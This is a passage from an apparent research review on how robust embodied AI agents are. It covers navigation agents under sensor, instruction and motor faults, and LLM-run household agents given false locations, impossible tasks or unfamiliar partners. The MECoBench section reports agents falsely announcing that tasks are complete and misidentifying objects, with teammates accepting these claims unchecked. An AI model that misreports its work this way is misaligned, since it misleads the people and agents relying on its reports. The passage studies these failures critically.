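Chattopadhyay and colleagues also found that agents generally collided more often under blur, speckle noise and drift, and more often still when an image fault and a movement fault occurred together. The agents finished farther from the goal. Their closest approach during the episode was also farther away, so many never got near enough for their choice of when to stop to matter.

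In object search, agents also failed because they misjudged when to declare arrival. They declared it too early, with the object out of range or out of sight, and they failed to declare it when the object was in range. To measure the effect of these errors, the researchers ended each episode automatically once the object was within range and in view. This raised success by 7 points to 38% in the clean condition, and by 14 points, from 4.57% to about 18%, under defocus blur with drift. Success with blur and drift was still less than half the clean rate, so most of the remaining loss came from failing to find the object.

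### Without GPS and a compass

Depth sensing protected the coordinate agents from spatter partly because their position sensor was perfect. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tested Occupancy Anticipation, a map-building agent that won the 2020 Habitat Challenge, a navigation contest. In a simulator without other noise, the version with depth succeeded in 92.5% of episodes with a clean lens and 94.8% with spatter. Under the contest's conditions, with noisy sensors, imprecise wheels and no GPS or compass, replacing the usual image noise with spatter cut success from 65.9% to 41.6%. Without GPS or a compass, an agent has to estimate its movement from successive images, and spatter probably makes that estimate less accurate.

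*The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation* (Zhao et al., 2021) shows how much navigation agents depend on position sensors. The agents' success rate at reaching target coordinates fell from 99.6% to 0.3% when they had realistic sensor and wheel noise and no GPS or compass. Adding visual odometry, which estimates the robot's movement by comparing images, raised the rate to 71.7%.

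This module also helped with faults in the images. Rajic (2022), in *Robustness of Embodied Point Navigation Agents*, tested two agents from the 2021 Habitat Challenge, one of which, VO2021, uses the code of Zhao et al. The project page, *embodied ai robustness*, lists 42 configurations: 17 with image faults, 5 with movement faults and 20 with both. VO2021 coped with low light, both kinds of blur and speckle noise, which Rajic attributes to the design of its odometry. It also coped when he removed the image noise that the contest normally adds, which is a distribution shift for an agent trained on noisy images.

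Both agents failed with altered colours, a narrower view, randomly shifted images and doubled wheel noise. Odometry did not protect against the shifted images, perhaps because a shifted image looks like the result of a movement that never happened.

### NavTrust: seven agents and a faulty depth sensor

In *NavTrust*, Jiang and colleagues also corrupted the depth sensor, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues had left clean, and added faulty instructions. They tested seven agents, three of which follow instructions. NaVid and Uni-NaVid are large video-and-language models that use only a colour camera, and ETPNav builds a graph of places from colour and depth images. The other four search for objects. PSL relies on a colour camera. VLFM and L3MVN build a map from depth and use a pretrained model to choose where to explore next. In WMNav, a vision-language model examines a panorama.

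The eight image faults are motion blur, low light with sensor noise, low light without it, spatter, lens flare, defocus, a black disc in the middle of the image, and frames that go black at random. The depth sensor faults are random noise, missing patches like those caused by glass, false echoes near corners and shiny surfaces, and coarse rounding. The five instruction changes are a new style, capital letters on key words, masking of less important words, a misleading phrase before the instruction, and a misleading phrase in the model's system prompt, the standing text that precedes every instruction.

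Jiang and colleagues give most losses with a percent sign, which could mean percentage points or a share of clean success. The figures below are in points, because that reading better fits their results for ETPNav. Its clean success rate on one set of instructions is 56%, and four rewritings of those instructions lower it by between 26% and 40%. ETPNav keeps 48% of its clean success on average across all instruction faults, which is consistent with the 29% to 54% it would keep if these losses are points, but hard to reconcile with the 60% to 74% it would keep if they are shares.

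Flare, spatter and blur from poor focus lowered scores by 6 to 7 points on average. In tests by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, which used a different severity scale, spatter lowered the score of a camera-only coordinate agent by ten times as much. Random black frames lowered scores by 22 to 27 points for the three camera-only agents and by 15 for ETPNav, but did not affect L3MVN's score. Of the image faults, low light with sensor noise hurt camera-only agents most, lowering NaVid's score by 29 points and PSL's by 31.

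Across the image faults, VLFM kept an average of 94% of the success it had with clean images, the most of any agent, while Uni-NaVid and NaVid kept 64% and 62%. But these agents differ in much more than their sensors. Jiang and colleagues credit part of VLFM's result to its vision-language model, which was trained on varied real-world pictures. The RobustNav comparison is better evidence for the value of depth because it pairs agents of the same basic design with and without a depth sensor.

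With faults in the depth sensor, the order changed completely:

| Agent | What it uses depth for | Clean success | Random depth noise | False echoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLFM | Map of free space and unexplored edges | 50% | 0% | 27% |
| L3MVN | Map of free space and unexplored edges | 50% | 2% | 34% |
| WMNav | Placing what it has seen in space | 55% | 49% | 47% |
| ETPNav | Choosing possible next waypoints | 56% | 53% | 53% |

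VLFM, the most robust agent when the camera failed, never succeeded under random depth noise. It uses depth to decide which parts of the floor are free and where the unexplored edges are. If noise fills the map with obstacles that don't exist, the system can have no usable route to a sofa even when its language side recognises it. WMNav extracts information from the colour image first and uses depth only to project that information into space, so bad depth readings have little effect on its decisions.

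ETPNav fits this explanation less well. It predicts waypoints from depth alone, yet it lost only 3 points to random noise. Its predictor is a trained network, which may average out noise in individual pixels better than a grid map does, though nobody has tested this directly. Missing patches hurt it more, cutting its success to 37%. Its resilience also seems to vary with the instructions and the severity of the fault. It kept an average of 87% of its success across the depth faults at severity 0.5, but only 62% on another set of instructions at severity 0.6.

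*Embodied-Navigator* (2026) supports the idea that how an agent uses depth matters more than whether it has it. Its agent picks a point in the colour image and reads the depth at that single pixel. Random depth errors averaging 16% of the distance lowered its success rate by only 2.8 points from 66.2%. The test was lenient, though, because the researchers moved the waypoint to the nearest free spot whenever an error put it inside a wall.

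### Rewritten, masked and unclear instructions

Putting key words in capitals changed success rates by at most 2 percentage points, but changing the style of the instructions lowered them far more. Jiang and colleagues had a language model rewrite each instruction in four styles. The friendly and novice versions lowered success by 13 to 18 points for NaVid, 24 to 27 for Uni-NaVid and 26 to 33 for ETPNav. The professional and formal versions, which used rarer words, lowered it by 22 to 26, 31 to 36 and 37 to 40 points, respectively. ETPNav reaches the goal 56% of the time with the original wording, so its success rate would fall to between 16% and 19% with the professional and formal versions. Some of the loss across all four styles may come from details that the language model dropped or altered.

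Masking raises a similar doubt. With half of the supposedly inessential words masked, NaVid lost 12 points, Uni-NaVid 21 and ETPNav 28. With all of them masked, the three agents moved almost at random. An agent that understood the rest of the instruction could have managed without inessential words, so either some of the masked words described the route and masking them changed the task, or the placeholders themselves confused the models.

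Jiang and colleagues suggest that ETPNav's performance fell most because its language component is small and learned from a narrow range of instructions. Its results in other languages support this explanation. ETPNav, which was trained on several languages, succeeded in 54% to 60% of episodes in each of American English, Indian English, Hindi and Telugu. Uni-NaVid, trained mostly on English, succeeded in 59% with American English, 12% with Hindi and 11% with Telugu. ETPNav handled changes of language far better than Uni-NaVid but changes of style worse, so a single score for "language robustness" would mislead a buyer.

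Many instructions are unclear before anyone alters them. In *What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) scored instructions for ambiguity, giving lower scores to more ambiguous ones. Route clarity averaged 51.7 in failed episodes and 77.3 in successful ones. The difference is large, but it doesn't show how many failures clearer wording would prevent, because long routes may be both harder to describe and harder to follow.

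### A small trial on a real robot

Jiang and colleagues then ran Uni-NaVid and ETPNav on a RealMan robot in a robotics laboratory. In clean conditions, each needed 25 steps to reach the goal. With simulated low light and noise, Uni-NaVid failed and ETPNav arrived in 50 steps. With random black frames, Uni-NaVid failed again and ETPNav took 52. With faulty instructions, only Uni-NaVid reached the goal, taking 41 steps with masked words and 55 with professional wording.

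This matches the pattern in simulation, where depth data helps with bad images and the larger language model helps with bad wording. But the researchers report step counts without the number of trials, so a failure could be one unlucky run. The faults were also digital alterations of the robot's inputs, not physical conditions such as a dark room. The trial did not include a faulty depth sensor, which did the most damage in simulation.

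Other real-world tests have found failures that such a step count can miss. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) describes agents that collided with obstacles because they had a narrow view and no distance sensor. In simulation, a collision often wastes a few steps, but a real one can end the run or damage the robot.

### Bodies that stumble, shake and drift

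*NavTrust* does not test motor faults, so the evidence on movement comes from other studies. In *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) put instruction-following agents in the bodies of humanoid, four-legged and wheeled robots in a simulator with full physics. The robots could now collide, get stuck or fall over. Agents trained in the usual simplified simulator lost 34% of their clean success rate. The loss would probably have been larger if the researchers had not removed routes with stairs, which the walking controllers could not climb reliably.

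Camera height, step accuracy, lighting and other factors all change at once in this comparison. Wang, Xia and colleagues traced most of the variation between robots to camera height. They also found that low light hurt camera-only agents much more than agents with depth sensing, as in RobustNav. Because camera height and angle affect performance, *View Invariant Learning for Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments* (2025) proposes a separate test with varied viewpoints.

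An agent's movement also shakes its camera. Wang, Fang and colleagues found that motion blur cut the success rate of StreamVLN, an agent with only a colour camera, from 57.0% to 35.3%, and an oscillating viewpoint cut it to 20.1%. For another agent, JanusVLN, motion blur cut SPL from 56.8% to 4.2%. Changes in lighting and camera height reduced performance by only about 10%. In RobustNav, the coordinate agent lost 3 points to motion blur. The severity of the blur is not comparable between the two studies, but the difference in tasks probably matters too, because StreamVLN must recognise the landmarks in its instructions and has no sensor for the direction of the goal. Wang, Fang and colleagues' own agent, StereoNav, lost only 8.2% of its success rate to blur, but it receives the target's location as a mark on its images, so it has an advantage over the other two.

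*Knocked Off Course* (Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar, 2026) tests disturbances that move the robot but leave its camera images intact. Three agents followed a person identified by a description through simulated buildings, over 2,102 episodes. A steady current pushed the robot one way, a worn wheel turned it slightly at each forward step, or gusts pushed it back and forth. At the highest severity, each disturbance was scaled to 48% of a normal step or turn. In a separate test, a bump turned the robot until the person was out of view, either at once or over several steps. The table shows the percentage of its success rate without disturbances that each agent lost at the highest severity. The 95% intervals extend at most about 3 points either way.

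| | Uni-NaVid | LightNav-0 | OmTrackVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean success rate | 61.6 | 91.5 | 78.0 |
| Lost to steady current | 66 | 47 | 59 |
| Lost to worn wheel | 54 | 7 | 80 |
| Lost to gusts | 36 | 19 | 33 |
| Lost to sudden bump | 81 | 91 | 95 |
| Lost to gradual bump | 69 | 44 | 90 |

Gusts did less harm than a steady current of the same strength, as expected, because random errors partly cancel out while constant errors accumulate. OmTrackVLA did better than Uni-NaVid in the current but much worse with the worn wheel, so their ranking depends on which fault is tested. The worn wheel barely affected LightNav-0, even though the fault acted on 80% of its steps, compared with 57% of Uni-NaVid's. LightNav-0 evidently uses its view of the person to correct a slow turn, but it can't do so after a sudden bump.

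To find out why the agents did not simply turn back, Zlotnikov and colleagues then trained simple decoders on the networks' internal signals. The decoders could usually identify which way a large bump had turned the robot, in two of the agents right up to the stage that chooses the action. Recovery was also possible, because a scripted controller that knew the true direction found the person again more often in every combination of agent and dataset, using only the robot's ordinary turns. But the agents barely used the information about direction. When the researchers swapped the decoded direction for its mirror image inside the network, the agent's turn changed by only a few percent as much as when the bump itself was mirrored.

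Errors in a robot's estimate of its own position can be less serious. *ERA* (2026), an object-search system, kept 95% of its 70.1% success rate when its position estimate drifted by an average of 0.96 metres and 11.4 degrees by the end of an episode. These errors were random at each step and averaged zero, so a constant bias, such as one caused by an undersized wheel, could be harder to handle. The benchmark in *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* (2026) includes both kinds of error, with a constant bias in the robot's movements and zero-average errors in its position readings. *FloorPlan-VLN* (2026) reports that agents following a floor plan also had relatively stable success rates as small movement errors accumulated.

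### Drones

Drones have had much less testing, and their clean scores are often low. *LookasideVLN* (2026) describes a simulated drone that follows spoken-style directions through a city by working out where landmarks are relative to itself. Its success rate fell from 14.7% to 13.2% when its depth readings had random errors of 5 metres, and to 11.1% with errors of 20 metres. The drops are small in percentage points, partly because the drone can still tell a landmark's direction when it misjudges the distance, but they amount to 10% and 24% of the clean score.

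Real flights provide demonstrations more than measurements. In *A Hierarchical Onboard Vision-Language-Navigation Framework for Aerial Robots in Complex Environments* (2026), a drone flew in dim light in one test and, in another, steered around a person who stepped into its path, then continued with its instruction. These flights show that the system can handle such conditions, but they don't measure how often it succeeds or how much its performance drops.

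*Vision-Language Models as copilots for Autonomous UAV Navigation* (2026) reports the opposite outcome in simulation, where a drone's performance collapsed when the researchers degraded its environment. A conventional program steered the drone by detecting lines and reading QR codes, with a vision-language model as copilot in some versions. In the degraded environment, the drone either failed at intersections or relied on the copilot to interpret what was still visible, which larger models did better than smaller ones.

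## How do agents run by language models cope with wrong information?

In simulated homes, agents run by language models still complete most tasks when some of the object locations they receive are false, but fail most tasks when they receive no locations. They also make plans around objects that don't exist and seldom refuse an impossible instruction.

### From images and messages to actions

A multimodal language model takes text and images as input and produces text. It cannot turn a wheel or close a gripper, so researchers connect it to a program that converts its text into actions. In *MECoBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such a program for VirtualHome, the simulator of household routines. Before each action, the agent's camera looks front, back, left and right, and the program joins the four images into one panorama. It sends this to the model with a prompt containing:

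- the task, such as putting a magazine on the coffee table
- a description of each object and a list of places where it may be
- earlier actions, the result of the last one, and progress towards the goal
- the agent's own notes on each room
- recent messages from other agents

The model first decides whether to send a message. It then chooses one action, such as walking to another room, opening the fridge or grabbing the wine, and updates its notes. The model describes the object in words, so a decoder matches that description to one of the objects in view before the simulator carries out the action.

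With this design, the agent can't drop a glass, because the simulator does the grasping. But nothing in the prompt marks a false location as less reliable than a true one. The next prompt also repeats any mistake in the agent's notes, so errors can build up much as they do in navigation.

Feedback from the simulator corrects some of the agents' mistakes. In *From Language to Action* (2026), many models interpreted literally an instruction to put all the objects on the shelf and tried to pick up a large television. The simulator blocked the action, and the agents reported the failure but still put away the mug, the box and the cube. This kind of feedback arrives only when an action fails, so an agent that puts the wrong object on the table gets no warning.

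### Degraded images

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboStressBench*, tested the models' vision separately from their actions. They asked 16 models about 7,183 images with physical difficulties such as poor light, reflections, transparent objects and clutter. Some questions ask the model to mark an object or a free spot in the image, and others ask about spatial relations, the state of an object or the next step in a task. Some images are edited versions of clean ones, which allows a comparison on the same questions:

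| Model family | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on edited images | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 51.0% | 35.5% | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.5 | 53.5% | 36.8% | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.6 | 64.3% | 40.1% | 0.62 |
| InternVL3.5 | 10.0% | 9.9% | 0.99 |
| Molmo2 | 12.2% | 11.5% | 0.94 |

Qwen3.6 lost the most accuracy but was still the most accurate on the edited images. InternVL3.5 and Molmo2 lost almost no accuracy because they had answered so few questions correctly before the edits, like the teams in *AgentComm-Bench* that ignored all messages.

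On the full set, GPT-5.5 scored 46.2% and Gemini 3.1 scored 44.8%, while the best model, a version of Qwen3.5, scored 58.1%. Wu and colleagues give no clean scores for GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1, so these figures don't show how much the difficult conditions lowered their scores. GPT-5.5's score also depends heavily on how precisely it draws boxes. In nearly half of the examples, the model must locate a target object, and its box counts only if the area it shares with the correct box is at least 95% of their combined area. GPT-5.5 met this standard 15.0% of the time, but 80.3% of its boxes had an overlap of at least 50%, which may be enough for a robot to identify which cup to pick up. On questions about spatial relations, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate of all 16 models.

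The test also limits each answer to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), which leaves little room for reasoning. More importantly, the model gives one answer about one image, whereas a household agent can walk closer or look from another side. In RobustNav, accuracy at classifying photographs barely predicted success at navigation, so the 24 points that Qwen3.6 lost here can't be used to predict how many chores an agent would fail.

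Wu and colleagues also tried repairing the images. Their system identifies the difficulty, edits the image to reduce it, and gives the model both the original and the edited version. This raised the accuracy of a small Qwen3-VL model from 43.2% to 49.0%, but some edits altered details the model needed and turned right answers into wrong ones.

How much an agent needs its images depends on what else is in the prompt. In *CoCoBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested teams of agents on household tasks in AI2-THOR and found that removing the images did not substantially lower their performance. At each step, these agents receive a menu of high-level actions that fits the task and the current state of the room, so the menu probably reveals much of what the images would show.

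### Impossible instructions

An instruction can be wrong in many ways. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) lists cases in which a robot should not simply go ahead, such as when the object is absent, the robot lacks a necessary sensor or limb, two requirements contradict each other, or the instruction assumes something false about the room. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) includes cases that only the image reveals, such as an instruction to move a sofa through a doorway too narrow for it.

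Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *HEAL*, measured what happens when the objects in an instruction are missing. They gave 12 language models a household task and a written list of the objects in the scene, and asked for a formal list of goals, such as "the soap is in the washing machine". Then they changed either the task or the scene. The table shows the percentage of objects in the models' goals that were not in the scene, for tasks from VirtualHome:

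| Change | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| The task mentions an irrelevant, absent object | 2.9 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 12.8 |
| A necessary object is missing | 7.6 | 16.6 | 2.2 | 22.8 |
| The scene uses synonyms | 22.6 | 31.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| All necessary objects are missing | 36.8 | 14.4 | 6.0 | 37.6 |

Synonym errors differ from the others because the model has identified the right object. If it writes "bucket" for an object the scene calls a "pail", a program that looks up exact names will still fail. The errors in the last row are more worrying because the right response there is to make no plan. More reasoning did not reliably help. In this condition, Gemini 2.5 Flash named absent objects 36.0% of the time with its reasoning mode on and 18.4% with it off.

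These percentages don't include another failure, in which the model replaces a missing object with an unsuitable one that is present. Told to turn on a washing machine in a scene without one, one model set the goal of turning on the shower. Another noted that there was no cat to pick up, then set the goal of grabbing a pair of trousers. Both answers name only objects in the scene, so neither counts as an error. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash explicitly refused impossible tasks, and it did so inconsistently.

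Chakraborty and colleagues also gave three smaller models a chance to correct themselves. When all the necessary objects were missing, these models had originally mentioned a given absent object 66% to 71% of the time. General guidance reduced this to 55% to 61%, and feedback that named the absent objects reduced it to 25% to 42%. But giving the more effective feedback requires knowing which objects are actually present. Adding a second model may not be enough. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026) reports that using a general-purpose multimodal model, without special training, to check an agent's proposed actions brought no improvement.

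The models in *HEAL* are now old, so current models may refuse more often. The test also scored the goals without carrying them out. An agent in a simulator might search for the washing machine, fail to find it and change its plan, or it might turn on the shower.

### False and missing locations

*MECoBench* tests agents that can search. Each of its 96 tasks requires two to seven objects to be in particular places, such as plates and glasses on the kitchen table. Every task has a parallel version, in which all agents can enter every room, and a sequential version, in which each agent must stay in its own rooms and hand objects to the others.

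The agents normally receive the objects' true locations. For some parallel tasks, Liu and colleagues added false locations amounting to 30% of the list, or removed all the locations. The table shows success rates in percent. GPT-5-mini appears as gpt-5.4-mini in the paper's list of model identifiers.

| Model | Agents | True locations | False locations added | No locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
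| GPT-5-mini | 1 | 90.62 | 76.04 | 32.29 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 91.67 | 82.29 | 34.38 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1 | 58.33 | 54.17 | 21.88 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 | 75.00 | 69.79 | 26.04 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 85.42 | 78.12 | 29.17 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 | 88.54 | 81.25 | 29.17 |

A single GPT-5-mini agent lost 14.6 points when the list contained false locations and 58.3 points when there was no list. A partly false list is much better than none, presumably because the true locations are still there and a false one only wastes a trip. A list with only false locations could do far more damage.

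The success rate understates how much the agents without a list achieved, because it counts a task as failed if even one object is out of place. GPT-5-mini still completed 63% of the subgoals. Other models did much worse. A single agent run by InternVL3.5-241B fell from 83.3% to 2.1% without the list, although with it the agent had done almost as well as Qwen3.5-9B. Success with known locations therefore does not reliably predict how well an agent searches.

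Bad information may harm performance more than the table suggests. Liu and colleagues normally limit agents to 60 steps, but they allowed 80 when locations were false or missing, to leave time for searching. The single-agent scores with true locations are identical to those they report for the 60-step limit, so the agents with worse information probably had more time than those they are compared with.

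Extra information can also lower performance. Without locations, a pair of Qwen3-32B agents completed 26.0% of tasks when given descriptions of what the objects looked like, and 34.4% without the descriptions. Liu and colleagues suggest that models with weaker vision confuse objects that fit the same description. When the pair had the locations, removing the descriptions made no difference.

### Does a second agent add robustness?

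Liu and colleagues conclude that collaboration makes agents more robust to false information, based on the relative gain from adding a second agent. For GPT-5-mini, the second agent raised the success rate by 8.22% of its single-agent value when the list contained false locations, but by only 1.16% when all locations were true.

This relative gain is larger with false locations exactly when the pair has a higher retention than the single agent. The pair's retention is clearly higher for GPT-5-mini (0.90 compared with 0.84), but the two retentions are almost equal for Qwen3-32B (0.931 and 0.929) and Qwen3.5-9B (0.918 and 0.915).

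Pairs of agents coped with false locations only slightly differently from single agents. GPT-5-mini completed 14 fewer tasks alone and 9 fewer as a pair when given false locations. Qwen3.5-9B completed 7 fewer either way, and Qwen3-32B completed 4 fewer alone and 5 fewer as a pair. The only evidence that pairs are more robust is therefore a difference of five tasks with one model. One task is worth about one percentage point, so this difference is smaller than the standard error of such a comparison, which is about seven points if the runs are independent.

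The paper's other results weaken the case further. In their main comparison of models, Liu and colleagues give success rates with true locations of 80.2% for the Qwen3-32B pair and 93.8% for the Qwen3.5-9B pair, each five tasks higher than in the table above. Measured against these scores, the pairs lost 10 and 12 tasks to false locations, compared with 4 and 7 for the single agents. If the two sets of scores come from separate runs, repeating a run can change the result by as much as the advantage that GPT-5-mini's pair seemed to have.

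Pairs of agents were no more robust than single agents to missing locations. GPT-5-mini lost 58 points alone and 57 as a pair, Qwen3.5-9B lost 56 and 59, and Qwen3-32B lost 36 and 49. Without locations, a second agent raised the success rate for five of nine models, left it unchanged for one and lowered it for three. It raised the share of completed subgoals for all nine, so a second agent is useful when information is poor. But it is about as useful when information is good, so it improves competence more than robustness.

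### Larger teams

Liu and colleagues then varied the team size while keeping the total number of steps the same. With a limit of 60 steps, a single agent has all 60 and each member of a team of five has 12. The table shows success rates in percent on parallel tasks. The third row uses the longer limit of 80 steps.

| Team | 1 agent | 2 agents | 3 agents | 4 agents | 5 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
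| Qwen3-32B | 58.3 | 80.2 | 83.3 | 84.4 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, no messages | 58.3 | 58.3 | 50.0 | 46.9 | – |
| Qwen3-32B, no locations | 21.9 | 26.0 | 29.2 | 21.9 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.4 | 45.8 | 52.1 | 46.9 | 45.8 |

Performance rose with the first few agents and then fell, though the differences between two, three and four agents are mostly within sampling error. Without messages, larger Qwen3-32B teams did no better than smaller ones, so the improvement came from coordination and not just from having more agents. Messages matter even more in the sequential tasks, where agents have to meet to pass objects on. In those tasks, removing messages cut the success rate of a pair run by Gemma4-31B from 82.3% to 17.7%.

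One reason for the decline in large teams is that agents try to pick up the same object. This happened in 57.4% of episodes with five Qwen3-32B agents. The simulator gives the object to one of them at random and the others waste a step, whereas real robot arms might collide. Across all models and team sizes, parallel episodes with such a conflict had a success rate 9 percentage points lower than those without one. The conflicts may not explain the whole gap, since longer tasks are harder and also give agents more chances to reach for the same object.

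Some models do worse with even one partner than alone. InternVL3.5-241B succeeded in 83.3% of parallel tasks by itself but 71.9% with a second agent, and the two tried to grab the same object in 21.9% of episodes. The pair succeeded in only 3.1% of sequential tasks.

Newer models also do worse in larger teams. When Chen and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, in teams of two to four on 897 tasks, performance fell as teams grew, especially for the weaker open-weight models. The experiments varied team size, coordination and observations, but not whether the team's information was true, so they don't show whether these newer models would handle a false location better than GPT-5-mini did.

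### False beliefs that spread

Messages can also spread one agent's mistake to the whole team. In one *MECoBench* episode, an agent announced that all the items were on the bathroom counter and the task was complete. The task was not complete, but every agent then waited until the episode ended, even though their prompts include a line on progress towards the goal.

False announcements of this kind occurred in only 1% to 1.5% of episodes, all of which failed. Liu and colleagues describe the effect as a drop in success of 73.7 points in parallel tasks and 40.9 points in sequential ones. Because no episode with a false announcement succeeded, these figures are the success rates of the other episodes. Preventing every such announcement would raise overall success by less than one point.

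When an agent misidentifies an object, the error can spread to its teammates. In another episode, an agent picked up a bowl, identified it as the missing wineglass and put it on the table. Its teammates read that it had found the wineglass and reasonably stopped looking for it, but none of them had checked the claim.

*Done, But Not Sure* (2026) treats finishing a task and declaring it finished as separate abilities. Its prompt forbids agents to claim success just because the scene looks right.

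Agents sometimes correct themselves or each other, for example by pointing out that a teammate is holding milk instead of juice. Liu and colleagues looked at episodes in which an agent had picked up a wrong object, and compared those with such corrections to those without. After adjusting for the number of wrong objects, they found that episodes with corrections had a success rate 2.4 points higher in parallel tasks and 11.8 points higher in sequential ones. The corrections may not have caused the difference, because a model that notices a wrong object may also be better at the rest of the task.

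## Can agents cooperate with partners they were not trained with?

Agents that train with a single partner often cooperate badly with other partners. In one simulated tidying task, a robot's success rate fell from 98.5% with its training partner to 50.9% with a mixed group of partners. Training with varied partners removes much of this loss, and human partners make up for some of it by adapting to the robot.

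### How private conventions arise

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, use a simple foraging task in which two agents move on a grid with two goal squares, A and B. They earn a reward only when both stand on the same goal square, and the reward is the same for either one. The usual way to train agents for such a task is self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. Early in training, the agents happen to choose one square slightly more often. Agents that go there are then more likely to meet their partner, and the reward strengthens the habit. The agents thus learn a private convention, a choice that works only because the partner makes it too.

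Suppose two pairs train separately. The red pair settles on A and the blue pair on B. Their success rates in every combination are:

| | Red 2 | Blue 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Blue 1 | 0% | 100% |

Each pair scores 100% when its agents play with the partners they trained with. The 0% cells are cross-play scores, from agents that trained separately. Longer tasks contain many choices that partners have to coordinate, such as which way to walk round a table or who goes through a door first. If two pairs each settle five independent two-way choices at random, the chance that they agree on all five is 1 in 32.

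A new partner is therefore a distribution shift. If the partner sees the state s and picks action aᵖ with probability πₚ(aᵖ | s), the agent faces the transition probabilities

T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ πₚ(aᵖ | s) · T(s′ | s, a, aᵖ)

where the sum runs over the partner's actions. Replacing the partner changes πₚ and with it T′.

Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with an unfamiliar partner without practising together first. Researchers usually test it through cross-play or with human partners. In ad hoc teamwork, a closely related problem, an agent joins teammates that its designers don't control, and it may have to learn during the task what they can do. Some researchers use the two terms almost interchangeably.

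### Overcooked

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) made this problem measurable with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns 20 points, and the cooks try to serve as many as they can in 400 steps. In some of the five kitchens the cooks easily block each other, and in one neither cook can make and serve a soup alone.

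The researchers recorded people playing together, split the recordings into two sets, and trained a network to imitate the players in each set. They used one imitator as a training partner and the other as a stand-in for people in the tests. Agents trained by self-play scored very well with copies of themselves, but with the stand-in they struggled to match even an agent that only imitated people. An agent trained by trial and error alongside the training imitator did much better.

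Some of the drop was unavoidable because the stand-in was a weaker cook than the agents. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained another agent directly with the stand-in to estimate what a well-adapted partner could achieve. The self-play agents also scored far lower than that agent. The pattern was the same with real people, but weaker.

Self-play has produced agents that beat experts at Go and StarCraft, but these methods have failed to produce agents that cooperate well with unfamiliar partners. Carroll and colleagues attribute this to the difference between competition and cooperation. When one player's loss is the other's gain, an opponent's mistake can only help an agent that has planned for the best possible reply. (Opponents trained to make an agent fail are a separate problem.) When the players share a reward, a mistake hurts both. In the researchers' example, an agent chooses a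 branch that is worth 8 points if its partner makes the expected move. The partner makes a different move, and both get 1 point, the worst result in the game.

### Training with a population of partners

The usual remedy is to train with a population P of partners instead of one. The agent's policy π then maximises

J(π) = E[ S(π, πₚ) ], with πₚ drawn from P

where S is the expected total reward of the two together. Suppose half the partners in the foraging task always go to A and half always go to B. An agent that always goes to A succeeds half the time, while one that watches its partner's first steps and follows can succeed every time. If all the partners go to A, watching brings no advantage, however many partners there are. The population therefore has to be varied, and methods differ mainly in how they achieve this.

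Carroll and colleagues trained a population of agents with one another, regularly replacing the worst with altered copies of the best. These agents also did much worse with the human stand-in than with themselves, perhaps because copying made the partners alike. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes several later methods. Fictitious co-play trains self-play agents from different random seeds and keeps half-trained versions of them, so the learner trains with clumsy partners as well as skilled ones. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021) adds a reward for variety within the population. CoMeDi looks for partners that score badly with each other, but guards against partners that simply sabotage the task. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* trains a generative model of partners, using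 simulated agents or recordings of people, and then generates new partners from it.

Zhang and colleagues count over 700 papers on zero-shot coordination in Overcooked, almost all of which test agents with new partners in the same kitchen they trained in. Their own method varies both partners and layouts during training. In the foraging task, agents trained on one layout failed when the goals moved, even if they had trained with varied partners through fictitious co-play. Agents trained by self-play on many layouts could handle the moved goals but still developed conventions that new partners didn't share. When both the partners and the goal positions were new, these agents scored about half as much as agents trained with varied partners and layouts.

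The combined method also did best with people. In two Overcooked kitchens, 73 participants scored higher on average with its agent than with any of five others, and they rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. The agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, and removing that part clearly lowered its cross-play scores, so variety among training partners doesn't explain all of its success. Zhang and colleagues also measured how differently the partners in each population behave in the same situation. On a scale where 0 means identical behaviour, their own population came to 0.30 and CoMeDi's, the most varied, came to 0.43. CoMeDi's agents still scored lower in the game, so more varied partners don't by themselves produce a better cooperator.

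### Following and tidying in simulated homes

Overcooked has no cameras, and the whole kitchen is always in view. *Habitat 3.0* (Puig, Undersander and colleagues, 2023) added simulated people to the Habitat simulator and tested robots with them in homes that the robots had not seen.

In social navigation, the robot must find a walking person and follow 1 to 2 metres behind. A trained robot found the person in 97% of episodes, and a scripted robot with a map of the home found them in every episode, but about half of each robot's episodes ended in a collision. The simulated person takes the shortest path between random points in both training and testing, so the 97% measures how well the robot copes with new homes and is only weak evidence of how well it would cope with new partners. *Robots Ask the Way* (2026) extends the task to several people, who ignore the robot for a whole episode with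 a probability of 0.25, so the robot has to learn to give way.

The tidying task, social rearrangement, does test new partners. A robot and a simulated person must carry two objects to their proper places. The robot knows where the objects are and where they belong, and it can sense where its partner is, but not what the partner intends to do. Puig and colleagues trained robots with different sets of partners, then tested each robot with the same ten. The table shows success rates in percent:

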